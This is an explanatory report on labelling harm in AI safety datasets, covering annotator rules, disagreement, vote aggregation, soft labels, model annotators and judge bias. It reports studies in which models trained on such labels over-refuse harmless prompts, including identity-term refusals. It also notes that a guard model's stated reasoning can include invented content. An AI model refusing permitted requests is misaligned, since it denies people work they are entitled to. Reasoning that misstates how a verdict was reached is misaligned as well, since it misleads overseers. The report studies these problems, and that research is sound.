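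The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs of replies. Where they agreed on the better reply, annotators still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary.

That word is too strong for what they measured. The annotators had never seen the 21 principles, which come from a different project, and GPT-4o may have misread a principle. When GPT-4o itself served as an annotator, it went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, which mainly shows that it was consistent with itself. The gap between the two datasets is consistent with detailed instructions narrowing discretion, since Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "harmless" for themselves and PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators had a handbook. But PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, so they would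 probably agree more with GPT-4o, a closely related model, even without a handbook.

Rules can also be too narrow to cover what annotators notice. For *Just a Strange Pic*, a paper presented at the AIES conference on AI and ethics, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. Annotators marked whether each image was biased, sexually explicit or violent, rated how harmful it was to themselves and to others, and could add a comment.

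Many of the 5,372 comments raised matters outside the three categories. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions. Nearly half of these concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images that annotators had rated as not harmful. People also objected to distorted faces and red paint that looked like blood. They generally rated harm to others higher than harm to themselves, so a rule based only on whether something is "harmful" leaves out whose harm to rate, which affects the answer.

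A third of the annotators left no comments, so the study can't show how common these reactions are. Some of the reactions, such as alarm at a distorted face, also have no obvious counterpart in text. Wang and colleagues argue for more flexible guidelines that leave room for moral and emotional reasoning. A developer can benefit from this without counting every unsettling item as harmful. It can keep its categories and collect comments to find out what the categories have missed.

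### Detailed rules and open ones

A detailed rule makes labels more predictable and easier to correct, because a reviewer can point to the line that an annotator misread. But if the rule contains a mistake, every annotator who follows it will repeat that mistake. The salt example is probably a mistake of this kind. Four thousand milligrams is 4 grams, and the World Health Organization advises adults to eat less than 5 grams of salt a day, so the model's answer was roughly right. The author may have been thinking of sodium. Annotators who learned from this example would agree on the wrong label.

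A labelling rule can't cover every case, however detailed it is. Buyl and colleagues point out that making principles more specific reduces conflicts between them but leaves more cases that none of them covers. Adding principles to fill those gaps is likely to create new conflicts.

An open rule lets annotators respond to a harm that its writers never thought of. But the developer can't tell such a response from carelessness or personal taste, because all three produce the same label. For most purposes a detailed rule is the better starting point, as long as annotators can report cases that it handles badly. An open rule makes more sense early on, when the developer is still finding out what kinds of harm its data contain, or when it wants to know what annotators think.

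### The parts of a usable rule

The rule should begin by defining what annotators are judging, what counts as harm, and whose harm counts. For questions about medicines, the definition might be: "An exchange is harmful if the reply makes it more likely that a medicine will seriously injure the user or anyone else." An annotator who reads this knows to consider the reply as well as the question, and to think of people other than the user.

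The rule next lists inclusions, which here would cover a reply that overstates a safe dose and any dangerous dose the model gives to a user who has talked about hurting themselves or someone else. Exclusions matter just as much, because without them cautious annotators will mark everything that mentions an overdose. They would cover correct safety information, including the limits printed on a packet, and news or fiction about overdoses that contains no usable instructions.

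Borderline examples work best in pairs that differ in one detail. In one pair, two users ask the same question about paracetamol and receive the same correct figure. The exchange is harmless when the user has just found a child with an open packet, and harmful when the user has written that life isn't worth living. In another pair, only the figure changes, from correct to ten times too high. Most examples in BeaverTails stand alone, so an annotator learns that an exchange is unsafe without learning what would have made it safe. Ferrao and colleagues had all six annotators label the same 30 prompts before finalising the AIMS guidelines, and a trial like this is a good source of pairs.

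Finally, annotators need someone to ask about cases they can't decide. Questions of fact should go to a specialist. One prompt in ExpGuard asks for the steps to give a patient an enema using solutions for intravenous feeding. It reads like routine nursing, and only someone with medical training is likely to know that the procedure could cause infection or injury. Choi and colleagues had experts in each field label their test set for this reason. Gaps in the rule should go to whoever wrote it, with a note explaining what seems harmful and why no category fits. The writer can then add the case and the decision to the rule as an example, so that other annotators don't have to ask about similar cases.

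## Combining the labels of annotators who disagree

Annotators who follow the same labelling rule sometimes label the same item differently. A developer who needs one label per item must choose a rule for combining them, and that choice also sets a harm threshold.

If 30% of a developer's annotators would mark an item harmful, each of three annotators picked at random and working separately has a 30% chance of doing so. The chance that none of them does is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, so the item will count as harmful 65.7% of the time if one vote is enough. It will count as harmful 21.6% of the time under majority vote, and 2.7% of the time if all three must agree. The table gives the same chances for other items.

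| Annotators who would mark the item harmful | One vote is enough | Majority vote | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 65.7% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 97.3% | 78.4% | 34.3% |

Under the one-vote rule, an item is more likely than not to count as harmful once about 21% of annotators object to it. The threshold is 50% under majority vote and about 79% under unanimity.

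The result also depends on the number of annotators. With five annotators instead of three, the 30% item counts as harmful 83.2% of the time under the one-vote rule and 16.3% under majority vote. A developer who adds annotators to improve quality but keeps the one-vote rule will label more items as harmful, perhaps without noticing.

### Shared mistakes

These figures assume that annotators' labels are independent. Often they aren't, because annotators have read the same misleading example in the instructions or seen the same suggested label from a model. If all three always give the same answer, the item counts as harmful 30% of the time under every rule. If they share one answer half the time and judge independently otherwise, the chances are 48%, 26% and 16%, so the choice of rule matters less than it does when labels are fully independent.

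Correlated errors also remove much of the benefit of asking more people. If each annotator has a 30% chance of mislabeling a harmless item and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be wrong 21.6% of the time, and a majority of nine only 9.9%. But if all nine make the same mistakes, their majority will be wrong 30% of the time, as often as a single annotator, and their unanimous vote will make the wrong label look certain.

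### How often annotators disagree

Ji and colleagues report that the crowdworkers for BeaverTails agreed on 81.68% of safety labels but on only 60.91% of comparisons between two answers for harmlessness, where guessing would produce about 50%. Agreement on the comparisons was this low even though the crowdworkers saw each answer's safety label before ranking and had to place safe answers above unsafe ones. Most of the disagreement must therefore concern pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. For two similarly safe answers, the instructions favoured the one with more objective evidence, a more neutral stance and less legal risk, and these criteria can easily favour different answers.

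Raw agreement can also mislead when harm is rare. Imagine two annotators who label 100 items, each marking 10 harmful, and who never pick the same one. They agree on 80 items, all of them harmless, and on no harmful item at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

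By chance, both annotators would mark an item harmful 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and harmless 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance. If each had marked half the items harmful and they had still agreed on 80%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement.

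About 55% of the labels in BeaverTails are unsafe, so chance agreement is about 51%. If the published agreement rate of 81.68% is the share of paired labels that match, kappa is about 0.63.

Agreement was much lower in *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a study of harm to disabled people. The study collected 525 replies by giving 175 prompts to three language models. Two annotators from a group of four with lived experience of disability judged each reply. They agreed on 72.8% of the replies, not far below the rate in BeaverTails, but average kappa was only 0.31. Kappa was lowest for replies that might express pity (0.09) or ignore a person's disability (0.18). Annotators agreed most about physical danger and stereotyping.

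A fifth person then decided the 143 disputed replies, marking 57 harmful and 86 safe. The harm rate rose from 17.5% to 23.6%, but the two percentages have different denominators. The 17.5% leaves out every disputed reply, while the 23.6% covers all 525. One can also work out what other rules would have produced from the same labels:

| Treatment of disputed replies | Harmful replies | Harm rate |
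|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| Count them as safe | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| Let the adjudicator decide | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| Count them as harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

The models' measured harm rate could therefore be 13% or 40% with the same annotator labels. Leaving out the disputed replies would not have been neutral here, because it would have hidden a group of replies of which the adjudicator found 40% harmful.

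### Three causes of disagreement

Suppose a user makes a racist remark and the model changes the subject. The developer considers this safe, but three annotators mark it unsafe. One mistakenly judged the user's remark instead of the reply. Another couldn't tell from the instructions whether changing the subject was good enough. The third understood the policy but thinks the model should object to racism.

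Oesterling and colleagues call these causes operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. The annotator who judged the wrong text needs better training, and quality control should catch the error. The one who couldn't tell needs the developer to amend the labelling rule. Neither remedy helps with the annotator who disagrees with the policy, so the developer has to decide whether her view should count. That depends on whether she was hired to apply the developer's judgment, supply evidence or exercise authority.

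Ambiguity and differing values are often hard to separate. To clarify what a good reply to racism is, for example, the developer has to make a value judgment, and some annotators will disagree with whatever it writes.

### Inferring an annotator's rule from labels

Oesterling and colleagues built Annotator Policy Models, which estimate each annotator's working rule from the labels alone. A developer can use these instead of asking annotators to explain every label, which takes time and is often unreliable because people can't always report accurately why they made a decision.

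The researchers first had a language model list the concepts in a dataset that bear on safety, such as ammunition, and merged the near-duplicates. For BeaverTails, this left 483 concepts. Software then recorded which concepts appear in each text, whether or not they are harmful there. The researchers fitted a small model to each annotator's labels. One version gives every concept a weight of zero or more and predicts "unsafe" when the weights of the concepts present reach a threshold. The other produces a list of combinations, any one of which makes a text unsafe. Both versions treat a text as safe by default. To compare two annotators, a developer looks for concepts or combinations that appear in one annotator's model but not the other's.

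As a test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted models recovered the difference. They also fitted models to the labels of five language models, which also disagree with one another. The fitted models predicted between 71% and 83% of the labels on new texts, depending on the language model, so the paper's headline figure of more than 80% holds for only some of them. A fitted model is therefore useful for finding questions to ask an annotator, but it doesn't reliably describe how that annotator thinks.

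### Annotators' working rules in the DICES data

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The annotators were balanced by age group and ethnicity. A trust and safety expert also labelled every conversation.

Oesterling and colleagues looked for rules that individual annotators followed and the expert did not. Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, even when the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Still others objected to follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which can encourage the user to continue. The expert labeled all of these replies safe.

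When annotators judge the user's words, the researchers call it an operational failure; they attribute the other two patterns to policy ambiguity. The first classification is open to doubt. The annotation screen highlighted the chatbot's last turn, but Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content, so an annotator who judged the whole conversation may have been following the wording. If so, rewriting the questions would help more than retraining annotators.

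Careless work may also have contributed. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 annotators for low quality, but Oesterling and colleagues' study includes their ratings, since its total of 43,050 is 350 ratings from each of the 123.

Oesterling and colleagues compared demographic groups by fitting a model to the majority label within each group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked warmly about nature before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Annotators with college degrees called a suggestion to drink tea for a cough unsafe, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, while those with a high school education or less called it safe.

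Most groups had rules that caught conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A classifier trained on majority labels would not learn those objections. But the examples come from single conversations, and after Aroyo and colleagues removed the 19 annotators, only 28 millennials and 27 older people remained, so a few votes could reverse a group's majority. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that demographic identity causes the differences.

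Demographic traits appear to explain little of the variation in harm ratings by themselves. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts accounted for 27%. The traits' share is small partly because the prompts ranged from benign to clearly harmful, which leaves less variation for traits to explain. Even so, a developer can't assume that one annotator from each group will represent that group's views.

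### Majority vote and expert adjudication

Majority vote works well when annotators make occasional, unrelated mistakes, because the others usually outvote whoever is wrong. It works badly when most annotators share a misunderstanding, and it discards minority views even when the developer wants to know about them.

Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the model of the majority's labels, so that an objection from any group can count. This protects minorities who see a harm that others miss, but it doesn't help those who consider the majority too strict, because the models contain only reasons to call something unsafe. Each added group can lower the harm threshold but never raise it, so the developer should expect more false positives.

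Expert adjudication suits factual disputes, such as whether a dose is dangerous. When annotators disagree about values, the adjudicator's opinion just replaces theirs. In DisaBench, for example, the adjudicator was experienced in red teaming (deliberately provoking a model to find its failures) but had no lived experience of disability. Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the type of harm. They argue that such experience is necessary for judging these replies, yet they let someone without it decide the hardest 27%. By their own standard, the true harm rate may well be above 23.6%. They recommend several adjudicators in future, but this would solve the problem only if all of them had the relevant experience.

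Adjudicators also normally see only the disputed items. If two annotators each have an independent 30% chance of wrongly marking a harmless item as harmful, both will do so 9% of the time, and nobody will review the result. The proportion is higher when the annotators share a misunderstanding. A developer should also send the adjudicator a random sample of the items the annotators agreed on.

### Keeping the share of votes

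A soft label is the share of annotators who marked an item harmful. If 3 of 10 did, the label is 0.3. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for training a yes-or-no classifier, works with such fractions. For this label and a classifier score of *q*, it equals −0.3 log *q* − 0.7 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* is 0.3. Training therefore pushes the score towards the share of annotators who marked the item harmful.

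Training on majority labels can shift a classifier's scores away from the share of annotators who consider an item harmful. If 30% of annotators would mark each of 1,000 similar items harmful, majority votes among three annotators would label about 216 of them harmful, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to score such items at about 0.22. With soft labels, which record the share of annotators who marked an item harmful, it would learn 0.30. A cut-off score of 0.25 would therefore flag these items if the classifier were trained on soft labels, but pass them if it were trained on majority labels.

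The main difficulty is having too few annotators. Aroyo and colleagues note that most projects use three to five per conversation. With three, the measured share can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, and if the true share is 30%, the typical sampling error is about 26 percentage points. With the 104 annotators who remained in DICES, it is about 4.5 points. Few developers can pay for that many labels on every item, but a classifier can average out some of the error across similar items. A developer can also collect many labels for a small test set and few for the rest.

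Soft labels preserve mistakes as well as opinions. A share of 0.3 may mean that 30% of people find a joke offensive or that 30% of the annotators misread the question. Aroyo and colleagues release the votes with each annotator's age group, gender and ethnicity, so that others can check whether the objections come mainly from one group. Soft labels are the best choice when the developer wants to know how opinion divides and has already dealt with careless work and unclear questions.

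### Removing inconsistent annotators

Aroyo and colleagues removed annotators from DICES who seemed careless, such as those who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Experts had rated more than 40% of the conversations benign and the rest harmful to varying degrees, so giving them all the same label is good evidence that an annotator wasn't reading them.

Inconsistency is a less obvious problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators have no settled opinion to report. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the PluriHarms data, they found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated a request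 for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

To measure inconsistency more broadly, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance of the same annotator's ratings of randomly chosen prompts. A low ratio means the annotator is consistent. The more consistent half of the annotators was also stricter, giving ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

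In the paper's simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and used a rating of 50 as the line between harmless and harmful. Compared with draws from the whole pool, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, removing the inconsistent half changed 11.3% of the labels. The paper's headline result is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but that figure seems to add the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

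The paper also wrongly describes the 13.2-point gap between the two halves as the shift that filtering causes. Removing the inconsistent half would raise the average by roughly half as much. Both differences would probably be smaller on ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

Even an 11% change is large enough to matter, but its direction matters more. Removing these annotators lowers the harm threshold, though a developer might think of it as routine cleaning. It is also unclear whether the removed annotators are worse judges. PluriHarms prompts on the same theme are designed to differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who rates a general question about self-harm 20 and a request for methods 90 has a higher variance within the theme than one who rates both 90. Removing annotators with high variance may therefore partly select for people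 who rate everything on an alarming subject as harmful.

Repeated items are a fairer test, since an annotator has no good reason to rate the same text 10 and then 100. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They found that consistency varied gradually, with no separate cluster of bad annotators, so any cut-off for removal is somewhat arbitrary. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't use them to screen for consistency when hiring.

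Giving inconsistent annotators less weight avoids the sharp cut-off of removing them, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether either method improves the model trained on the labels. A developer who tries either should compare the share of items labelled harmful before and after. If it changes much, the developer has moved the harm threshold and should check a sample of the changed labels against the labelling rule.

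## Using language models as annotators

Human labelling is slow, and developers increasingly give the work to language models instead. The six students who labelled AIMS for Ferrao and colleagues needed a median of 57 seconds per prompt, which included writing a sentence about the user's goal. At that pace, one person would need about 1,370 hours to label the 86,759 training items in WildGuardMix, the dataset from which AIMS took its prompts, and collecting three labels per item would take three times as long.

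### How a model labels an item

The developer sends the model the labelling rule and one item, and the model returns a verdict. OpenAI released two models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. The rule goes into the system message, the part of the input reserved for the developer's instructions, and the item goes into the user message. The verdict can be a single digit (1 for a violation, 0 for none) or a longer record with the category, the rule that applies and a sentence or two of reasons.

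OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends writing a rule in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the rule, and four to six short borderline examples. It warns against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous items to a person. Most of this advice would also help human annotators.

Length is a bigger problem for the model. A rule of 400 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words) worked best in OpenAI's early tests, and adding further policies made the labels slightly less accurate. The guide suggests compressing each category of a long policy to 300–600 tokens. Even then, PKU-SafeRLHF's 19 categories would take up 5,700 to 11,400 tokens. A developer can shorten the categories further, which may change their meaning, or run each one separately, which takes 19 calls per item.

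The model's stated reasons can help a reviewer find a policy sentence that it misapplied, but they are weak evidence of how it reached the verdict. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy it received.

### From Constitutional AI to policies supplied at run time

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, made this kind of labelling widely known. For each label, a model received a request, two replies and a principle from the constitution, and chose the reply that fitted the principle better. These choices replaced human preference data about harmlessness, but people still supplied the preferences about helpfulness. Such a comparison doesn't set a harm threshold by itself, because the model has to pick one reply even if both are harmful or both are harmless.

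Guard models such as Llama Guard produce yes-or-no labels based on built-in definitions of harm. A developer who wants a different definition usually has to retrain them. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer can edit the policy and run the same model again.

Supplying a policy doesn't guarantee that a guard will apply it. *AdaGuard* (2026), which tests guards on policies written by users, notes that Qwen3Guard keeps its own fixed categories even when given a new policy. The likely reason, according to *SingGuard* (2026), is that ordinary guards learn to associate certain kinds of content with fixed labels. To prevent this, it trains on many versions of the policy, some reworded and some with rules missing, and works out the correct label again for each version.

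OpenAI's own results also show imperfect compliance. In an internal test with several policies at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model labeled only 46.3% of items correctly under every policy. One wrong label fails the whole item, so accuracy on individual policies can be much higher. If there were five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each.

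### Wording in place of a cut-off score

When a model returns only 0 or 1, the developer has no score to compare with a cut-off and has to move the harm threshold by editing the rule. OpenAI's sample policy on dangerous activities for teenagers covers stunts that "could realistically cause" serious harm, and it prohibits both praising them and explaining how to do them. If a developer changed the definition to stunts that usually cause serious harm, a video script about skateboarding down a handrail might be allowed, since most attempts end without a serious injury. If the developer prohibited only instructions, a post calling a choking game hilarious would be allowed.

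The Aegis data give a rough idea of how many labels could change if one sentence in a model's instructions changed. If the model was unsure about the same test items that annotators had marked "needs caution", changing "treat doubtful items as harmless" to "treat doubtful items as harmful" would reverse 12% of its labels.

Lowering a numeric cut-off can only add flagged items, while adding a sentence to the model's prompt may add some and remove others, and the developer can't tell how many without running the model. Some systems offer both controls. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), for example, lets a developer choose the harm categories for each request and set a separate sensitivity between 0 and 1.

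### Different models, different thresholds

Oesterling and colleagues had two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three small Qwen models label exchanges from the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails. Every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the exchanges. In one of the most disputed exchanges, a user asks how to make a floor slippery and the reply suggests water or floor wax.

The models received no written policy, only an instruction to classify the text as safe or unsafe. The result shows how far their default thresholds differ, and a detailed rule might bring them closer. The paper also estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the data. That is a guess, because it assumes that human annotators, who would have had instructions, would disagree as often as the models did.

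*Privacy Conductor* (2026) found differences between models even when a written policy existed, though its labels control who may see a document rather than describe harm. Under the original labels, the system should allow 259 of 2,520 releases of information and deny the other 2,261. When models supplied the labels, the system wrongly allowed 9 to 64 of the 2,261 (0.4–2.8%) and wrongly denied 26 to 100 of the 259 (10–39%) across seven configurations. The paper concludes that choosing the model is itself a policy decision, which is probably true of harm labels too.

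### New human labels for WildGuardMix prompts

AIMS compares automated labels with people's. Ferrao and colleagues gave students WildGuardMix's harm categories but hid its labels. The students' labels matched the originals on 72.5% of the prompts.

The original labels came from several sources. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had language models write most of the training prompts, some harmful and some benign, and first labelled each prompt by what the model had been asked to write. GPT-4 then labelled the prompts that were paired with generated replies, as well as the replies themselves, and the researchers recategorised items that didn't match their intended labels. They used OpenAI's moderation classifier to label prompts from real conversations, and took other prompts from older safety datasets. The 72.5% therefore measures agreement with a mixture of methods, not the accuracy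 of one model annotator.

The students' agreement with the original labels also reflects difficult prompts, since the AIMS prompts all had harm scores between 0.35 and 0.65. The students often disagreed with one another too, with a kappa of 0.55. If they marked about half the prompts harmful, two students would have agreed on about 78%, which is not much better than their agreement with the original labels. By contrast, when Rao and colleagues had people check 500 generated items, GPT-4's labels agreed with the people's majority on 92% of prompts and 82% of replies. An audit can report high average agreement even when agreement near the harm threshold is much lower.

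The disagreements went in both directions. The students changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The overall share of harmful prompts rose by only 2.9 percentage points, so a developer who compared just the two totals would have missed most of the changes. Changes from safe to harmful affected 18.7% of the adversarial prompts, which disguise a request with role-play or similar tricks, and 7.0% of the rest. (The paper describes these as shares of the prompts first labelled safe, but they average to 15.2% only as shares of all prompts.)

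Ferrao and colleagues also trained the same classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels. Its average F1 score on other data was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students'. This favours the human labels, but the gain is small given that more than a quarter of the labels had changed.

### The bias of an automated judge

An automated judge is a model that labels other models' replies, usually to measure how safe they are. *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as the judge to evaluate a new training method. Three of the paper's authors then checked 152 of GPT-4o's labels, half of them "safe" and half "unsafe".

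| | "Unsafe" verdicts changed to safe | "Safe" verdicts changed to unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 7 of 76 (9.2%) | 1 of 76 (1.3%) |
| Annotator 2 | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0 of 76 (0%) |
| Annotator 3 | 15 of 76 (19.7%) | 3 of 76 (3.9%) |
| Average | 11.8% | 1.8% |

The paper gives the averages as 11.33% and 1.67%, slightly below what its own counts produce. It concludes that GPT-4o is stricter than people. But the check is small, and one annotator changed three times as many "unsafe" verdicts as another. The annotators also had an interest in the result, because a strict judge would make their method's safety scores look like cautious estimates.

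Even if the rates are right, they don't show that the judge overstates total harm. GPT-4o called about 92 of every 1,000 replies from the paper's best model unsafe. At the rates in the table, people would change about 11 of those 92 verdicts to safe and about 16 of the 908 "safe" verdicts to unsafe, for a total of 97 unsafe replies. The judge gives nearly ten times as many "safe" verdicts as "unsafe" ones, so it makes more mistakes on them in total despite a lower error rate.

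Hashemzadeh and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with other models on 500 samples. On average, GPT-5 gave the same safety label as GPT-4o 90.9% of the time, Claude Opus 92.1% and Llama Guard 3 84.1%. This agreement is some evidence against errors peculiar to GPT-4o, but it doesn't rule out errors that the models share. The remaining disagreements can also greatly change the measured rate of harm. The paper describes GPT-4o and Claude Opus as consistent, but GPT-4o labeled 9.2% of the best model's replies unsafe and Claude Opus labeled 4.7% unsafe.

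### What a developer gains and risks

A model annotator makes it practical to relabel a whole dataset whenever the rule changes. It also doesn't tire or apply the rule differently after a week. Fewer people have to see disturbing text. In Hashemzadeh and colleagues' study, only the three authors read the responses for the human check, and they could skip any.

OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard is slower than ordinary classifiers and needs more compute, and it uses small classifiers internally to choose which content its reasoning model should examine. Those small classifiers help set the harm threshold, because the reasoning model never applies the policy to content they pass over. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so collecting such labels may be worth the expense for an important category of harm.

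The main risk is that a model annotator will repeat the same mistake across the entire dataset. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 questions from nurses about fatal doses. If one of three human annotators considers such questions harmful, the other two will outvote them. A single model annotator with the same bias may mark nearly all 1,000 as harmful, and a model trained on those labels will learn to refuse such questions from nurses.

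An evaluation can miss a model's labeling mistakes if it relies on the same model. Rao and colleagues had people label WildGuardMix's test set, then inspected the items where GPT-4 disagreed with the human label. This check could not reveal mistakes that GPT-4 and the annotators shared. GPT-4 had also helped to label the training data, so a guard trained on those data could repeat a shared mistake and be scored as correct.

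### Adopting a model annotator

A developer who wants a model to label 100,000 exchanges about medicines, for example, should start with a reference set that people label under the same rule, without seeing the model's labels. Part of the set should be a random sample, which shows how the model will do on ordinary exchanges. Another part should consist of borderline cases, with results reported separately so that easy exchanges don't hide poor performance near the harm threshold.

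The developer then compares the model's labels with the reference labels and measures false positives and false negatives separately. A random sample may contain too few harmful exchanges to measure false negatives well. If 5% are harmful, a sample of 300 will include only about 15, so the developer has to look for more. The developer also needs enough harmless exchanges to measure false positives. If the model flags 12% of 76 harmless exchanges, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, and with 300 it is about 4.

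The developer should next rewrite the rule several times without changing its meaning and count the labels that change. If many do, the labels depend on incidental wording. The developer should also change the rule's meaning, for instance by removing the exception for dosage limits printed on a packet. Exchanges that quote those limits should then be labelled harmful, and the other labels should stay the same. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image guards in this way, by keeping the image fixed and switching between two policies that require opposite answers.

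People should review the exchanges whose labels changed when only the wording changed, those on which two different models disagree, and those the model marked as ambiguous. They should also review a random sample of the rest, since a model can be consistently wrong. If reviewers keep reversing the same kind of verdict, the developer should correct the rule and have the model relabel all 100,000 exchanges, because the unreviewed ones will contain the same error. A new version of the model needs the same checks before it replaces the old one, even if the rule hasn't changed.

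## Deciding which errors matter more

Whether people or models do the labelling, some labels will be wrong. To choose between false positives and false negatives, a developer needs to know how each kind of error affects a model trained on the labels and how serious those effects are.

### What a wrong label teaches

False positives in the labels lead to over-refusal. If annotators mark a correct answer about dangerous paracetamol doses as harmful, a guard model trained on that label learns to block such answers, and a language model trained to avoid harmful replies learns to refuse the question. If they make a false negative error and mark a reply that recommends ten times the safe dose as harmless, the language model learns to give similar answers. In preference data, either error can reverse a pair, so that a refusal ranks above a good answer or a dangerous answer ranks above a safe one.

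*CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the preference labels in a PKU-SafeRLHF training set. Every training method did worse as the share of flipped labels rose. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a reward model, was highly sensitive to the flips. But random flips introduce both errors at once, so the results can't show how much damage each error does. A better test would mislabel only safe replies in one run and only unsafe replies in another, then measure over-refusal and compliance after each.

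### Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data

In the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset, the preferred reply is the one that crowdworkers found less harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred replies. Only 11.8% declined the request or explained what was wrong with it. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had preferred them because the alternative was worse.

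The crowdworkers followed their instructions. The error arises later, when a developer reads "less harmful" as "harmless". *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports the same problem in PKU-SafeRLHF, where GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred replies unsafe. The dataset's own annotators marked fewer than half of all exchanges unsafe, so GPT-4o-mini probably applied a much lower harm threshold. To address the problem, Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one.

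To see what models learn from Anthropic's data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models without extensive safety training. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then applied DPO. They tested the resulting models on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words or topics.

| Model | Training data | Refused harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts |
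|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Helpfulness part only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | Full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia | Helpfulness part only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia | Full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT | Helpfulness part only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT | Full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |

After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused a third of the harmless prompts and failed to refuse almost 40% of the harmful ones. Some of the "refusals" were probably failures to answer. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the trained models often apologised for not understanding the question, much like the failed replies that crowdworkers had preferred.

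### Who receives the wrong refusals

The same audit found large differences in refusal rates between groups. When the researchers put different identity terms into the same prompts, the GPT-2 model refused 92% of the harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with the word "older". Words such as "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness part of the data, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness part, so a model could easily learn to associate words like these last two with refusal.

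To test this explanation, the researchers removed every example whose prompt contained an identity term and retrained the models. The GPT-2 model's refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2%, but Pythia's rose slightly. All three models also refused fewer harmful prompts, so part of the change may reflect weaker safety training.

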